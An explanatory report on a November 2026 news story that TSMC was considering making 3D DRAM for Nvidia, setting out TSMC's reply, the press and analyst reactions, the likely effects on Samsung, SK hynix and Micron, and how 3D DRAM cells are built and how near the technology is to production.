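# What a TSMC entry into 3D DRAM would mean for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron

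## The November 2026 report, TSMC's statement and the chips involved

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is a computer's working memory, which holds the data the processor currently needs. A DRAM chip stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the data is lost when the power goes off. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron Technology of the United States make most of the world's DRAM.

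Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, but it is not one of the main memory makers. Its biggest customer is Nvidia, which designs the processors behind much of today's AI. On 6 November 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that TSMC had started planning to make 3D DRAM, a new type of memory, at Nvidia's request. TSMC responded that its business is making logic chips for other companies. It has announced no move into memory and may never make one. The report drew attention because memory is scarce and expensive, and because a manufacturer of TSMC's size could in principle weaken the hold that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have on the market.

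### Who makes what in an Nvidia accelerator

Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC has been one from the start. TSMC pioneered the "pure-play" foundry in 1987, according to the company profile in ISES's *K.C. Hsu*, a speaker page from a semiconductor industry event. A pure-play foundry does not compete with its customers by selling chips of its own design.

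Chips are made in factories called fabs. A fab takes in thin discs of silicon called wafers, builds many identical chips on each one layer by layer, and sends the wafers on for cutting. Companies state a fab's capacity in wafers per month. TSMC makes logic chips for Nvidia. Logic chips compute, while memory chips store data. Both kinds are made on silicon wafers, but different companies dominate each and use different factories.

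An AI accelerator, the unit that Nvidia sells for training and running AI models, needs both a processor and memory. The processor handles enormous amounts of data and would sit idle if the memory could not deliver the data fast enough. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a memory maker builds by stacking finished DRAM chips on a logic chip called the base die. The base die manages the traffic between the memory and the processor. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron supply these stacks. TSMC makes the processor and then joins it closely with the memory in one unit, a step called advanced packaging.

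TSMC therefore already handles a great deal of memory without making the cells that store the data. Memory shortages also hurt TSMC, because an accelerator can't be finished without its HBM. *La fame di memoria di Nvidia potrebbe cambiare anche TSMC* (Notarianni, 2026) makes the same point about Nvidia, which needs extra memory capacity because a bottleneck can delay complete systems. Notarianni also relays that Nvidia has asked all three memory producers to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for the base die of NVHBM, a custom HBM for its future accelerators. TSMC would then make the logic chip at the bottom of the stack, and the producers would continue to make the DRAM above it.

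3D DRAM would take TSMC a good deal further. Ordinary DRAM has a single layer of memory cells. 3D DRAM has several layers within one chip, so more bits fit on the same area of silicon. HBM also builds upwards, but it is a stack of separate, finished chips. The memory makers sell HBM today, while 3D DRAM is still in development. A company could combine the two by stacking 3D DRAM chips into an HBM unit.

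### What The Information reported

In the original article, *TSMC Weighs Making Advanced Memory Chips to Capture More AI Spending*, Liu reports that TSMC is "considering" an expansion into advanced memory manufacturing, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Everything after that opening sentence is paywalled, and most of the details in circulation have come through other outlets.

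Parekh (2026) quotes the report's central passage at length in an *AI* newsletter. According to the passage, TSMC "recently started drawing up plans" to make 3D DRAM "at the request of Nvidia, its biggest customer". The reason given is that the AI boom has caused an intense shortage of memory chips, prices have soared, and chip designers such as Nvidia and Apple are looking for more supply. Apple raised the prices of its devices earlier in 2026 and cited the cost of memory.

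"Considering" and "drawing up plans" are different degrees of commitment, but they are compatible. Large manufacturers plan many things they never build, so the report is best read as claiming only that TSMC has begun to work out how it could make 3D DRAM.

The most detailed account of the practical plans is 張 (2026), *台積電將進軍先進記憶體戰場？*, published on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk the day after the report. According to this article, Hsu Kuo-chin, the TSMC vice president who oversees advanced packaging, leads the project. TSMC may build a new fab, and is also looking at buying an existing plant and converting it to memory production, as Micron did for DRAM with a fab it bought in 2026. TSMC has apparently not settled on either option. *台積電據報考慮拓展先進記憶體晶片生產*, a short Hong Kong Economic Journal item carried by now財經, adds that it is unknown how TSMC intends to obtain the facilities or when production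 would begin.

No investment decision or sum of money has been reported. Notarianni notes that there is also no official timetable, production volume or fab under construction. It is unclear what Nvidia asked for, because "at the request of" could mean that it only asked TSMC to study whether it could make 3D DRAM, which would cost Nvidia almost nothing. The phrase could also mean that Nvidia offered to pay for part of a fab or commit to buying its output for years, which would give TSMC a far stronger reason to act.

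The Information's two sources with direct knowledge are a respectable basis for a business story, and the account is specific, with details of a product, a customer, an executive and two possible routes to a factory. But "direct knowledge" does not establish that either person works at Nvidia or TSMC, so it is unclear how well they knew what Nvidia had asked for or how far TSMC's planning had gone. Within a day or so, the story had also appeared in many other places, including a Central News Agency dispatch, *傳台積電布局3D DRAM 專家：應會以共同開發或驗證為主* (吳, 2026). These versions all rely on The Information and its two sources, so they add no evidence that the planning took place.

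The motive in Liu's headline, to capture more AI spending, is at least plausible. During 2026, profits from the AI boom had shifted towards memory makers. By the time TSMC's shareholders met in June, Samsung and SK hynix had each earned more than TSMC in a single quarter, according to TechNews' *台積電股東會》魏哲家：維護夥伴關係，台積電不會採記憶體廠般突然暴漲報價做法* (2026). C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told the meeting that the company has to make money but that stable partnerships are the foundation of its business, and that it would not suddenly raise prices as memory makers had. His remarks came five months before the report and concerned pricing, but they suggest that TSMC's management was well aware of the shift in profits. They also suggest that it valued good relations with the companies around it, which would make open competition with the memory producers awkward.

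### Hsu Kuo-chin's role

The choice of executive is the most informative detail in the story, if it is correct. The Information lists Hsu among the subject tags of its article, so the outlets repeating the story are not the only source for this detail.

Hsu, who appears in English-language material as K.C. Hsu, is TSMC's vice president for integrated interconnect and packaging in research and development, according to the biography in TSMC's *Executives*. Hsu is responsible for developing the methods TSMC uses to join several chips into one system, including stacking them. SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. K.C. Hsu*, a programme entry for a trade event at the end of August, lists the same duties but gives the title as vice president for advanced packaging technology development. Hsu was previously Micron's country manager for Taiwan and ran the company's operations there, including two manufacturing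 sites. Hsu had also worked at TSMC earlier, as president of its first fab in the United States. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported Hsu's return to TSMC's packaging department in November 2021.

This gives TSMC an executive who knows both advanced packaging and how to run DRAM plants. This rare combination does not amount to expertise in 3D DRAM, which requires a manufacturer to form working memory cells in layers inside the chip, whereas packaging joins existing chips. A country manager is responsible for factories, people and output, and other people usually design the memory cell. In its biography of Hsu, TSMC stresses experience in transferring technology, raising yield (the share of manufactured chips that work) and expanding production at new fabs. A company would want those skills if it planned to run a partner's memory process in a new or converted plant. That is only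 an inference from Hsu's career, and nothing in the accounts of the report confirms that TSMC has such a partner in mind.

Hsu's position as a vice president for research also suggests that the project is exploratory. 張's description of Hsu as overseeing TSMC's advanced packaging business is a little broad. According to TSMC's own list of executives, Hsu develops packaging technology, Jun He runs the packaging operations, and Y.P. Chyn, one of two co-chief operating officers, is responsible for all the company's fabs. If TSMC were close to committing to a memory fab, reports would probably mention Chyn's organisation as well.

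### TSMC's statement

Neither TSMC nor Nvidia had answered a request for comment from Reuters when 張 wrote on 7 November. TSMC did reply to Tom's Hardware, a computer hardware site, which published the reply the same day in *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request*. A spokesperson wrote that the company always concentrates on its core business, "which is dedicated IC foundry" (an IC, or integrated circuit, is a chip). The spokesperson described the company's mission as being "the trusted technology and capacity provider of the global logic IC industry" and said that this would hold for years.

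Neither sentence of TSMC's statement mentions memory, Nvidia or The Information's article. If the story were false, TSMC could have said so, but its spokesperson instead restated what the company does. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in concluding that the statement "essentially means a denial", and its headline even drops the "essentially". Notarianni reads the statement more carefully, as cooling expectations that TSMC will enter the DRAM market but leaving open whether the preliminary work that the two sources described took place.

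The spokesperson's statement is consistent with several possibilities. TSMC may never have studied 3D DRAM, and the two sources were either wrong or had inflated a customer's enquiry into a plan. It may have looked into 3D DRAM and dropped it. Or Hsu's group may be working on it now as one research project among many, while the company stays focused on its core business, as the spokesperson said. The statement is, however, evidence against a firm decision to become a large memory manufacturer, because a listed company that had made that decision would be taking a considerable risk by describing its future in terms of logic alone.

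A foundry makes chips that others design, whatever those chips do. If Nvidia or a partner designed a 3D DRAM chip and TSMC only manufactured it, TSMC would still be a dedicated IC foundry in the ordinary sense, and the spokesperson's first sentence would remain true. Only the word "logic" in the second sentence would conflict with that arrangement. If TSMC designed memory chips and sold them under its own name, it would be giving up the model on which it built its business. The accounts of the report do not specify which of these Nvidia wanted.

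TSMC's past offers some support for the looser reading. According to the company's list of executives, another vice president, C.S. Yoo, brought a 0.35-micron DRAM process into production in 1996, after becoming deputy director of a programme for several kinds of memory. Notarianni's remark that TSMC has not made memory cells directly is not quite right. This history means that TSMC's managers once saw no contradiction between running a foundry and making DRAM, though a thirty-year-old process is no evidence that the company could make modern DRAM, let alone 3D DRAM.

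The coverage of 9 November added little. Hsiao (2026), in *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia*, wrote that TSMC had "pushed back" on the story, which is a fairer description than "denied". TechNode's *TSMC reaffirms logic foundry focus after report on 3D DRAM plans* (2026) relied on the reply to Tom's Hardware. TSMC, Nvidia and The Information appear to have issued no fuller statement by early December. Nvidia's silence is more frustrating because Nvidia knows whether it made the request and what it offered in return.

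## How analysts and the press read the report

Most reactions appeared between 7 and 9 November. Journalists and commentators in South Korea, Taiwan, Europe and the United States all relied on The Information's account, so they disagreed only about what would follow. Korean newspapers wrote mainly about the danger to Samsung and SK hynix. Commentators in Taiwan doubted that TSMC would reach mass production, and European writers paid more attention to Nvidia's need for memory.

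### One supplier for processor, memory and packaging

The Seoul Economic Daily made the fullest Korean argument on 7 November, and 張 (2026) relayed it on Newtalk the next day in *三星、SK海力士壓力大 韓媒：台積電進軍記憶體恐整碗端走AI晶片供應業務*. The newspaper reasoned that if TSMC could make memory as well as Nvidia's processors, it could package them together and control the whole supply chain without outside memory suppliers. The paper considered this a severe challenge for Samsung and SK hynix.

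The newspaper saw two commercial risks for the Korean firms. TSMC's customers could get memory and foundry work from a single supplier, which would weaken the Korean firms' bargaining position. TSMC could also sell memory to the many companies that already buy its foundry and packaging services, so it wouldn't have to look for customers.

The point about negotiations might hold even if TSMC sold little memory. In August, Money Today (2026) reported that large technology companies were increasingly approaching Samsung and SK hynix with offers of long-term supply agreements to secure their volumes. A buyer who expected TSMC to offer memory in a few years would have less reason to commit for so long, or could hold out for lower prices in the later years of a contract. However, an unconfirmed plan with no factory and no date gives a buyer very little to bargain with.

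The idea that TSMC would control the whole chain is exaggerated. TSMC would first have to turn 3D DRAM into a product that works beside a processor, and it would keep packaging other companies' HBM until its own output met all its customers' needs. Samsung already uses the single-supplier model. It makes memory, runs a foundry and does advanced packaging, and according to the Korean business daily Edaily, it promotes its HBM as a "one-stop" service covering all three. Samsung plans to use its own 2-nanometre process for the base die of HBM5, the eighth generation of HBM, after using 4-nanometre dies up to HBM4E.

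Edaily expected SK hynix to move closer to TSMC as customers order more custom HBM. TSMC's entry would therefore give Samsung a rival with a business model like its own, but would put SK hynix in competition with a partner. The Seoul Economic Daily, as 張 relays its argument, does not distinguish between the two companies.

Although the newspaper was alarmed, it didn't expect TSMC to weaken the Korean firms' position soon. Manufacturers must still solve technical problems before they can stack memory cells vertically, and stable yields and mass production may take several years. Samsung and SK hynix have long experience with DRAM and HBM, and both are developing 3D DRAM, as is Micron, so TSMC would have trouble catching up quickly. 張 left this caution out of the headline, which uses "carry off the whole bowl", a Taiwanese idiom for taking everything.

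Other Korean outlets made similar points with less argument. Edaily asked in the headline of *TSMC, HBM 이웃 되나…"첨단 메모리 직접 생산 검토"* (2026), published on 8 November, whether TSMC will become a neighbour of HBM. Its opening line mistakenly says that TSMC is considering increasing its production of advanced memory, but TSMC makes no DRAM today. In *엔비디아가 부른 TSMC 'D램 개발'…삼성·SK '메모리 3강' 흔드나*, written for the news agency Newspim on 9 November, 서 (2026) said that a new variable had emerged in the global memory market and asked whether it would shake the "big three". 서 also mentioned TSMC's earlier DRAM production, which most of the coverage leaves out.

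On the same day, 김 (2026) wrote in the Segye Ilbo article *美매체 “TSMC, D램 제조 사업 진출 검토”* that TSMC's entry would increase competition in the market that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron dominate. This is hard to dispute, because any new producer adds some competition. The effect on prices would depend on how much memory TSMC sold and when.

### Joint development before mass production

The Central News Agency reported on 7 November that Liu Pei-chen, who directs the industry database at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, thought the plan was not entirely impossible, given the technology TSMC already has and its customers' wish to spread their supply risks. (The author of The Information's article is a different Liu.)

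Liu Pei-chen gave reasons for and against a TSMC entry into memory. Memory has become the main bottleneck for AI chips, supplies are tight and prices are high, so Nvidia is looking hard for capacity outside Korea. TSMC holds patents on advanced packaging and on vertical structures relevant to 3D DRAM, and could extend that work to memory. But memory plants are extremely expensive, margins in memory differ greatly from those in logic manufacturing, and a direct entry could damage TSMC's cooperation with SK hynix.

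Liu Pei-chen therefore expected TSMC to limit itself in the short term to joint development or trials of specialised technology, rather than rush into mass production of standard memory. In joint development, TSMC would share the work and cost with a partner, presumably one that already knows how to make memory cells. A trial would mean making test chips to find out whether a design works before anyone pays for a factory.

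That forecast is compatible with The Information's report, which concerned early plans for one special type of memory at one customer's request. TSMC could develop 3D DRAM with a partner, make small quantities for Nvidia and never produce a standard memory chip. The industry figures in Taiwan whom Hsiao cited on 9 November thought a large-scale entry into DRAM unlikely in the near term, but that does not rule out a small project, or a large one later.

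Some of Liu Pei-chen's reasons are stronger than others. The dispatch attributes tight supply and high prices to three Korean makers, but only two of the three big producers, Samsung and SK hynix, are Korean. Nvidia already buys from the third, Micron, so a wish for non-Korean memory explains at most part of its interest in TSMC. Nvidia could also buy more from Micron if Micron had more memory to sell.

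The argument about margins would have been stronger a few years ago, because memory is no longer the less profitable business in 2026. Parekh puts the three producers' gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the chips, at 75% or more. Margins this high attract new competitors, but the margins may be gone by the time a new fab is ready, since memory prices have tended to collapse after a boom. Tom's Hardware likewise described memory as a possible new business for TSMC that would be prone to cyclical risks.

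The point about SK hynix is stronger, because TSMC needs SK hynix's HBM to finish Nvidia's accelerators. Competing with SK hynix would put that relationship at risk, but a joint project with the company could avoid the conflict. Liu Pei-chen did not name a likely partner, and the dispatch gives no sign that TSMC is in talks with one.

### Nvidia's impatience and the difference from HBM

In Poland, Maciej Gajewski's 7 November article for Spider's Web, *Nowy gracz na rynku RAM. Wchodzi prosto na teren gigantów* (2026), focused on Nvidia. Gajewski wrote that the company apparently no longer wanted just to wait for memory. An AI system needs enormous amounts of memory as well as processors, so expanding the supply of only one moves the bottleneck to the other.

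Nvidia may well be impatient, but its finance chief, Kress, sounded calmer in public. According to Money Today, Kress said the company was working closely with its three memory suppliers to expand capacity, and described the shortage as a sign of the surging demand behind Nvidia's growth. A finance chief has good reason to sound relaxed about a shortage, so these remarks don't settle what Nvidia wants. They do suggest that a request to TSMC would supplement Nvidia's work with the three producers rather than replace it.

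Gajewski's article was more careful than its headline, in which a new player walks straight onto the giants' territory. Gajewski explained that TSMC had not approved an investment and might never do so, and that 3D DRAM is not the same as HBM.

張, summarizing The Information's report, describes 3D DRAM as a way to store more data in a given space and HBM as a way to move data faster. TSMC would therefore not compete for Nvidia's HBM orders as soon as it made its first 3D DRAM. TSMC or another company would first have to build the new chips into HBM stacks, or Nvidia would have to find another place for them in its systems. Parekh calls 3D DRAM the next generation of the chips that sit next to every AI processor, which would be right only if 3D DRAM ends up inside HBM.

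Notarianni, writing for Italian readers on 8 November, connected the story to the price of ordinary computers and phones. The three producers are putting a growing share of their investment and wafers into memory for servers and AI, which is much more profitable, so the supply of the types used in PCs and phones is growing more slowly. TSMC's 3D DRAM would probably affect buyers of PCs and phones only indirectly, if at all. If Nvidia bought some of its memory from TSMC, the three producers could use the freed capacity for other products, but they could equally sell it to another AI customer.

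Europa Press' *TSMC estudia fabricar chips de memoria avanzada DRAM 3D impulsado por Nvidia* (2026) is the least cautious account of the report. The Spanish agency's article of 9 November begins with TSMC considering a move into memory, but by the last paragraph TSMC "intends" to make the chips and compete with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The Information cited two people with direct knowledge, whom Europa Press describes as sources connected with TSMC. That description would make the story more reliable, but the passages that other writers quote from the original don't support it. The article also omits TSMC's statement, which Tom's Hardware had published two days earlier.

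### Whether the writers took account of TSMC's statement

The omission is easier to excuse in the earliest articles, 吳's dispatch and 張's relay of the Seoul Economic Daily, because the statement had only begun to circulate on 7 November. Liu Pei-chen's forecast fits what TSMC said about keeping to its core business, but the dispatch bases the forecast on costs, margins and partnerships, so it is a separate reason to doubt a large entry.

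The writers who did discuss TSMC's statement disagreed about whether it was a denial. Tom's Hardware treated it as one in effect, while Parekh, whose newsletter appeared on 8 November, called it careful and "not a denial". According to Parekh, TSMC also said that it does not comment on rumours. If so, Parekh is right, because declining to comment on a rumour neither confirms nor denies it. But the reply that Tom's Hardware quoted contains no such sentence, and Parekh does not give TSMC's exact words.

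Tom's Hardware still considered what would happen if the report were true. It thought memory could greatly expand TSMC's role in the AI supply chain, but it also asked in its subtitle whether TSMC needs to make DRAM to profit from it. TSMC already earns money from packaging HBM and could earn more from NVHBM base dies. Both kinds of work let TSMC share in the boom without paying for a DRAM fab or competing with the companies whose memory it packages.

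Parekh also reported that TSMC's shares rose on the news. This is weak evidence of what investors thought of the plan, because chip shares rose generally that day. According to a Newtalk headline on the US session of 6 November, TSMC's American shares rose 6.33% and the Philadelphia index of chip stocks rose 4.21%, after strong jobs figures. The report therefore accounts for at most about two percentage points of TSMC's gain, the amount by which it exceeded the index's.

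### Four separate claims

Most of the coverage treats four predictions as one, though any of them could come true without the others: memory supply would increase, the three producers would lose some control of the market, Nvidia would depend less on them, and TSMC would grow stronger.

The prediction of more supply follows most directly from the report, but it requires TSMC to produce working chips in large numbers. A new fab would add capacity to the industry. A converted plant would also add memory but reduce output of whatever the plant made before. A trial line like the one Liu Pei-chen expects would add almost nothing.

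The Korean newspapers fear a weaker oligopoly, in which the few large sellers have less power over prices. More supply would not guarantee that outcome. If TSMC made 3D DRAM jointly with one of the three producers, output could rise while that producer kept control of the technology and a share of the profits. Conversely, buyers might win better terms before TSMC sold any chips, if they and the producers believed TSMC would enter the market.

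Parekh adds that TSMC would not be the only challenger. The Chinese memory maker CXMT already had about 10% of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4%. If Samsung, SK hynix and Micron lose market share over the next few years, TSMC may therefore not be the cause.

Gajewski and Liu Pei-chen both describe Nvidia as looking for more memory than its current suppliers can provide. Buying from TSMC would reduce its dependence on those suppliers, but it would then rely more on TSMC, which already makes and packages its processors. The Seoul Economic Daily is concerned about what a single supplier would mean for Samsung and SK hynix, but relying on one should concern Nvidia too. Nvidia would also need some assurance that TSMC would not sell the new memory to Apple or another large customer instead.

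Almost everyone expects TSMC to gain. The idea comes from The Information, which wrote that the move would give TSMC "an even bigger share of the AI hardware supply chain", in a passage that Parekh quotes. But a bigger share may not make for a better business, because TSMC could end up with an expensive memory fab just as prices fall, after straining its relations with SK hynix to get it.

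## How 3D DRAM works and how close it is to production

Nobody mass-produces 3D DRAM yet, and SK hynix hopes to start in 2031. TSMC would therefore be trying to make a product that its rivals don't yet sell. How soon TSMC could affect the memory market depends largely on how hard 3D DRAM is to make.

### How a DRAM cell stores a bit

A DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor stores a one when it is charged and a zero when it is empty. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and a wire called the bitline. Another wire, the wordline, controls all the transistors in a row of cells.

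To read a row, the chip sets each bitline to half the full voltage and then switches on the row's transistors. A full capacitor slightly raises the bitline's voltage, and an empty one slightly lowers it. A circuit called a sense amplifier detects the change and amplifies it. Reading disturbs the stored charge, so the amplifier immediately writes the value back. Refreshing a row is the same operation without sending the data anywhere, and a DRAM chip typically refreshes each row every 64 milliseconds.

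The change on the bitline is small, and its size depends on how the charge divides between the capacitor and the wire:

change in voltage = (V / 2) × Cs / (Cs + Cb)

V is the full voltage, Cs is the capacitance of the cell (the charge it holds per volt) and Cb is the capacitance of the bitline. *System-Technology Co-Optimization of Bitline Routing and Bonding Pathways in Monolithic 3D DRAM* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses 4 femtofarads for Cs and 20 for Cb in D1b, a recent generation of Samsung's ordinary DRAM. With V set to one volt for illustration, the change is about 83 millivolts, and a full capacitor holds only about 25,000 electrons. The paper puts the usable signal in D1b lower, at 54 millivolts.

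A smaller capacitor would give a weaker signal, and leakage would erase it sooner, so DRAM makers have to shrink the cell's area without losing much of the charge it stores.

### Why flat cells are hard to shrink

For decades they did this by making the capacitor narrower and taller. Capacitors are now such tall, thin cylinders that it is very difficult to make millions of them alike, according to Patel, Koch and Xie (2024) in *Intel GenAI For Yield, TSMC CFET & 3D Stacking*. Progress has slowed as a result. DRAM density used to rise about a hundredfold in a decade but only doubled in the most recent one, Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) calculate in *The Memory Wall*. The industry has gone from 19 to 11 nanometres in steps of just one or two, according to Lin and Hsiao's *DRAM process development direction*. Micron's technology chief, Scott DeBoer, said in October 2026 that DRAM "is nearing atomic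 limits at this point" (Tom's Hardware, *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*).

Engineers measure a cell's area in F², where F is the smallest feature that the process can print. The industry moved from 8F² cells to 6F² cells, which measure 3F by 2F and have been standard since the early 2010s (이, 2026, *'4F²' 두고 갈라진 한·미·중 D램 삼국지… 정공법이냐 우회로냐*). A 4F² cell, measuring 2F by 2F, would take up a third less area at the same F, so 50% more cells would fit in the memory array.

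To reach 4F², manufacturers stand the transistor upright beneath the capacitor. This leaves the capacitors very close together, but 이 explains that they still need some space so they don't topple or interfere with one another. Samsung hopes to gain room by making the cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonding the two. SK hynix has published research on a similar combination. Micron has given up on 4F² after two decades of research. It expects higher costs, fundamental limits to further shrinking and no meaningful gain in density, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM*.

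4F² cells still form a single layer, so they are flat DRAM, but a company that learns to bond a memory wafer to a control wafer for 4F² DRAM can use the same skill for 3D DRAM. Micron will get this practice too, because it plans to bond wafers in a later flat generation called 1ε. However, any improvement in flat DRAM also raises the number of layers a 3D chip needs to beat it.

### Building the cells in layers

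Flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, moved to 3D years ago. The most complex flash chips already had more than 200 layers in 2024, according to heise's *Huge RAM*. DRAM is harder to stack because each cell needs somewhere to store a fairly large charge. Jacobs, in *DRAM manufacturers explore new designs to overcome 3D stacking hurdles*, calls this the primary obstacle. A flash cell stores its charge inside the transistor, but a DRAM cell also needs a capacitor.

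The process usually begins with a stack of alternating thin films of crystalline silicon and silicon-germanium. Samsung, SK hynix and the Belgian research institute imec have all built prototypes this way. The silicon becomes the transistors, and the silicon-germanium holds the silicon layers apart until the manufacturer removes it. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so each silicon-germanium film is under strain. The strain builds as the stack grows, and if it becomes too great, the crystal develops defects that can make the transistors leak current.

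The manufacturer then etches narrow openings through the whole stack to divide the films into separate cells. Lee and colleagues' simulated design with silicon transistors has 137 layers and is 9.6 micrometres high, so an opening 100 nanometres wide would be nearly 100 times as deep as it is wide. Openings this deep tend to taper or bend, so the cells at the bottom differ from those at the top.

The shape of the openings also affects the cell spacing and the width of the transistor channel, which carries the current. If the manufacturer etches holes and then widens them sideways, it must either space the cells further apart or accept a channel only about 40 nanometres wide. Lee and colleagues propose etching long lines instead, which leaves a 70-nanometre channel with cells 100 nanometres apart.

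Next, the manufacturer hollows out a space at the end of each silicon strip and coats it with a conductor, an insulator and another conductor, which form a capacitor lying on its side. The capacitor no longer has to be tall, but its length takes up area on the chip. The insulator has to cover every cavity evenly, including those at the bottom of the stack, because charge would leak through any thin spot.

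*Stratum* (2025), a proposal for an AI memory system based on 3D DRAM, describes one way to wire the cells. The wordlines run horizontally within the layers and end in a staircase, so that a vertical contact can land on each one. The bitlines run vertically and connect to cells in every layer. This keeps the signal similar from layer to layer, but a large number of bitlines must then connect to the control circuits.

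Those circuits can sit on a separate wafer that the manufacturer bonds to the memory array. In hybrid bonding, copper pads on the two wafers join directly, without solder. Lee and colleagues calculated that connecting every silicon-cell bitline to its own amplifier would require pads only 0.26 micrometres apart, which they consider too close to be practical. They add small selector transistors on top of the array so that several bitlines can share a connection, with only one active at a time. The pads can then be 0.75 micrometres apart, which they consider manufacturable. With the selectors, the bitline's effective capacitance is 6.6 femtofarads, compared with 20 in D1b, so the simulated signal is stronger than D1b's, at 130 millivolts with silicon transistors. In the full 137-layer design, losses from longer wiring and disturbances reduce the signal to 70 millivolts.

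SK hynix is considering a similar separation. It could make the cells and the control circuits with different processes, each suited to its purpose, according to *SK Hynix pushes deeper into logic for next-generation 3D DRAM* (Wang, 2026). At an SK hynix forum in September, two of the company's vice presidents named making DRAM control circuits at logic foundries as a direction for future memory, according to *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "메모리 시장 '곡선도로'…고객 시선서 기회 찾아야"* (권, 2026). April Lee, who leads TSMC's business development for AI and high-performance computing, took part in the panel discussion.

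This suggests that TSMC could take part in 3D DRAM by making the control wafer while a memory company makes the array of memory cells. That would be logic work, which TSMC's spokesperson described as the company's business. The existing producers would still supply the cells, so the arrangement would do little for a customer trying to reduce its dependence on them.

### Leakage, disturbance and yield

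Even a perfectly shaped 3D DRAM cell may lose its charge too quickly because of the floating-body effect. In flat DRAM, the silicon beneath the transistor can carry away stray charge, but in 3D DRAM the transistor sits in an isolated strip, so stray charge collects there and can make the transistor leak when it should be off.

Row hammer is a separate problem in which repeatedly switching the same wordline on and off can disturb the charge in nearby cells. *Row Hammer Effect and Floating Body Effect* (2025) used a computer model of a small array, based on a five-layer prototype, to study both problems. The model covers disturbances along three axes, since a cell in 3D DRAM has neighbours above and below it as well as on its own level. TrendForce reported that SK hynix found the performance of its experimental 3D DRAM chips unstable compared with flat DRAM.

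Each extra layer also adds a chance of failure. For illustration, if each layer had a 99.9% chance of working and failures were independent, about 90% of 100-layer chips would work. If each layer had a 99% chance, only about 37% would. Real DRAM has spare rows and columns to replace faulty ones, so losses from small defects would be lower. Spares help much less when a bent opening or a bad bond ruins cells in many layers at once.

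### Oxide transistors and cells without capacitors

Some developers make the transistors from oxide semiconductors instead of crystalline silicon. These materials, such as compounds of indium, gallium, zinc and oxygen, leak very little current. Manufacturers can deposit them as thin films, so they don't need to grow a perfect crystal through dozens of layers. Kioxia, a Japanese flash memory maker, and a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have each built layered prototypes with oxide transistors.

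In Lee and colleagues' simulations, oxide transistors also allow smaller cells. A chip with 87 oxide layers would store as much per square millimetre as one with 137 silicon layers, and its stack would be 6.9 micrometres high instead of 9.6. But the transistors have to remain stable through years of use. The Kioxia and Chinese teams tested this, along with endurance and how long the cells kept their data. Oxide transistors may be the better choice, but the DRAM industry has far more experience with silicon.

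A more radical approach removes the capacitor. One type of cell stores charge in the body of the transistor, using the same floating-body effect that causes problems in ordinary 3D DRAM. Another uses two transistors and stores the charge on the gate of the second, so the chip can read the cell without draining it. Without a capacitor, the cell can be much smaller and the process can resemble that of 3D flash. Neo Semiconductor, an American company, took this approach in its original 3D X-DRAM design. But such cells hold much less charge, so even a little leakage matters. The leading DRAM makers' silicon prototypes all keep the capacitor.

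### How many layers a useful chip needs

The density of a 3D DRAM chip depends on the area of its cells as well as the number of layers. If a sideways cell covered ten times the area of a flat one, for example, the chip would need ten layers to match the density of flat DRAM and twenty to double it.

According to HardverFokusz.hu's *2031-ben indulhat az SK hynix 3D DRAM gyártása* (2026), SK hynix engineer Choi Kang-sik told a forum at Seoul National University that 3D DRAM needs about 75 layers to match the density of 1c, the current generation of flat DRAM. SK hynix wants its first product to have 100 layers. If density rises in proportion to the number of layers, that product would store only about a third more than 1c in the same area.

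Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. Their 137 silicon layers would give about six times the density of D1b, which implies a break-even point of around 23 layers. D1b is one generation older than 1c and somewhat less dense, but that explains only a small part of the gap between the two estimates. The main reason is that their cells are much smaller than SK hynix's estimate implies, and nobody has built a 137-layer array of them. Choi's figure is the safer guide to a first commercial product because SK hynix has to manufacture what it designs.

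A one-third density gain over 1c may no longer be an advantage over flat DRAM by 2031. Micron's next flat generation, 1δ, should store over 20% more per unit of area and enter production in the second half of 2027, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Új technológiai ütemtervet mutatott be a Micron* (2026). Tsai's *Samsung advances 1d DRAM roadmap; pilot production eyed by end-2027* (2026) reports that Samsung expects the first volume production of its own next generation, 1d, by the end of that year. Samsung's 4F² DRAM could follow around 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung and CXMT Advance 4F² DRAM as Micron Develops 3D Options*. If 4F² delivered its full theoretical density gain of 50%, Samsung's flat chips would be denser than SK hynix's first 3D chips and could arrive about three years earlier.

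The case for 3D DRAM therefore rests mainly on later products with more layers. By Choi's figures, 200 layers would store about 2.7 times as much as 1c and 300 layers four times as much, which flat DRAM is very unlikely to match. SK hynix can reach 100 layers with existing equipment, but 200 or 300 would require it to build the stack in several sections and use hybrid bonding. HardverFokusz.hu expects SK hynix to license a bonding technique called Xtacking from the Chinese flash maker YMTC.

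3D DRAM could store more data per wafer and still cost more per bit. Patel and colleagues wrote that it may need half as much lithography, the printing of patterns with light, which is among the most expensive steps in chipmaking. One printed pattern can shape many layers at once, but the manufacturer needs many more machines for etching and depositing films. As a hypothetical example, if a 100-layer wafer held a third more data than a conventional one but cost twice as much to process, each bit would cost 50% more. DIGITIMES reported in 2025 that industry observers had warned about SK hynix's plans, saying production costs would rise with the number of layers.

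### 3D DRAM compared with HBM

HBM has thousands of connections to the processor, which give it high bandwidth, meaning it can move a lot of data per second. *"2040년 HBM 36단·낸드 2000단"…메모리 기술 경쟁 가속* (권, 2026) reports that the current generation, HBM4, stacks 12 to 16 DRAM chips and moves 3 to 3.6 terabytes per second. Adding layers of cells to a 3D DRAM chip doesn't give it more connections to the outside, so its bandwidth stays limited unless the designer also adds connections. 3D DRAM may respond faster, though. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the chip could open and close a row in about 10.5 nanoseconds, compared with 21.3 for D1b, and used about 60% less energy to read or write a cell.
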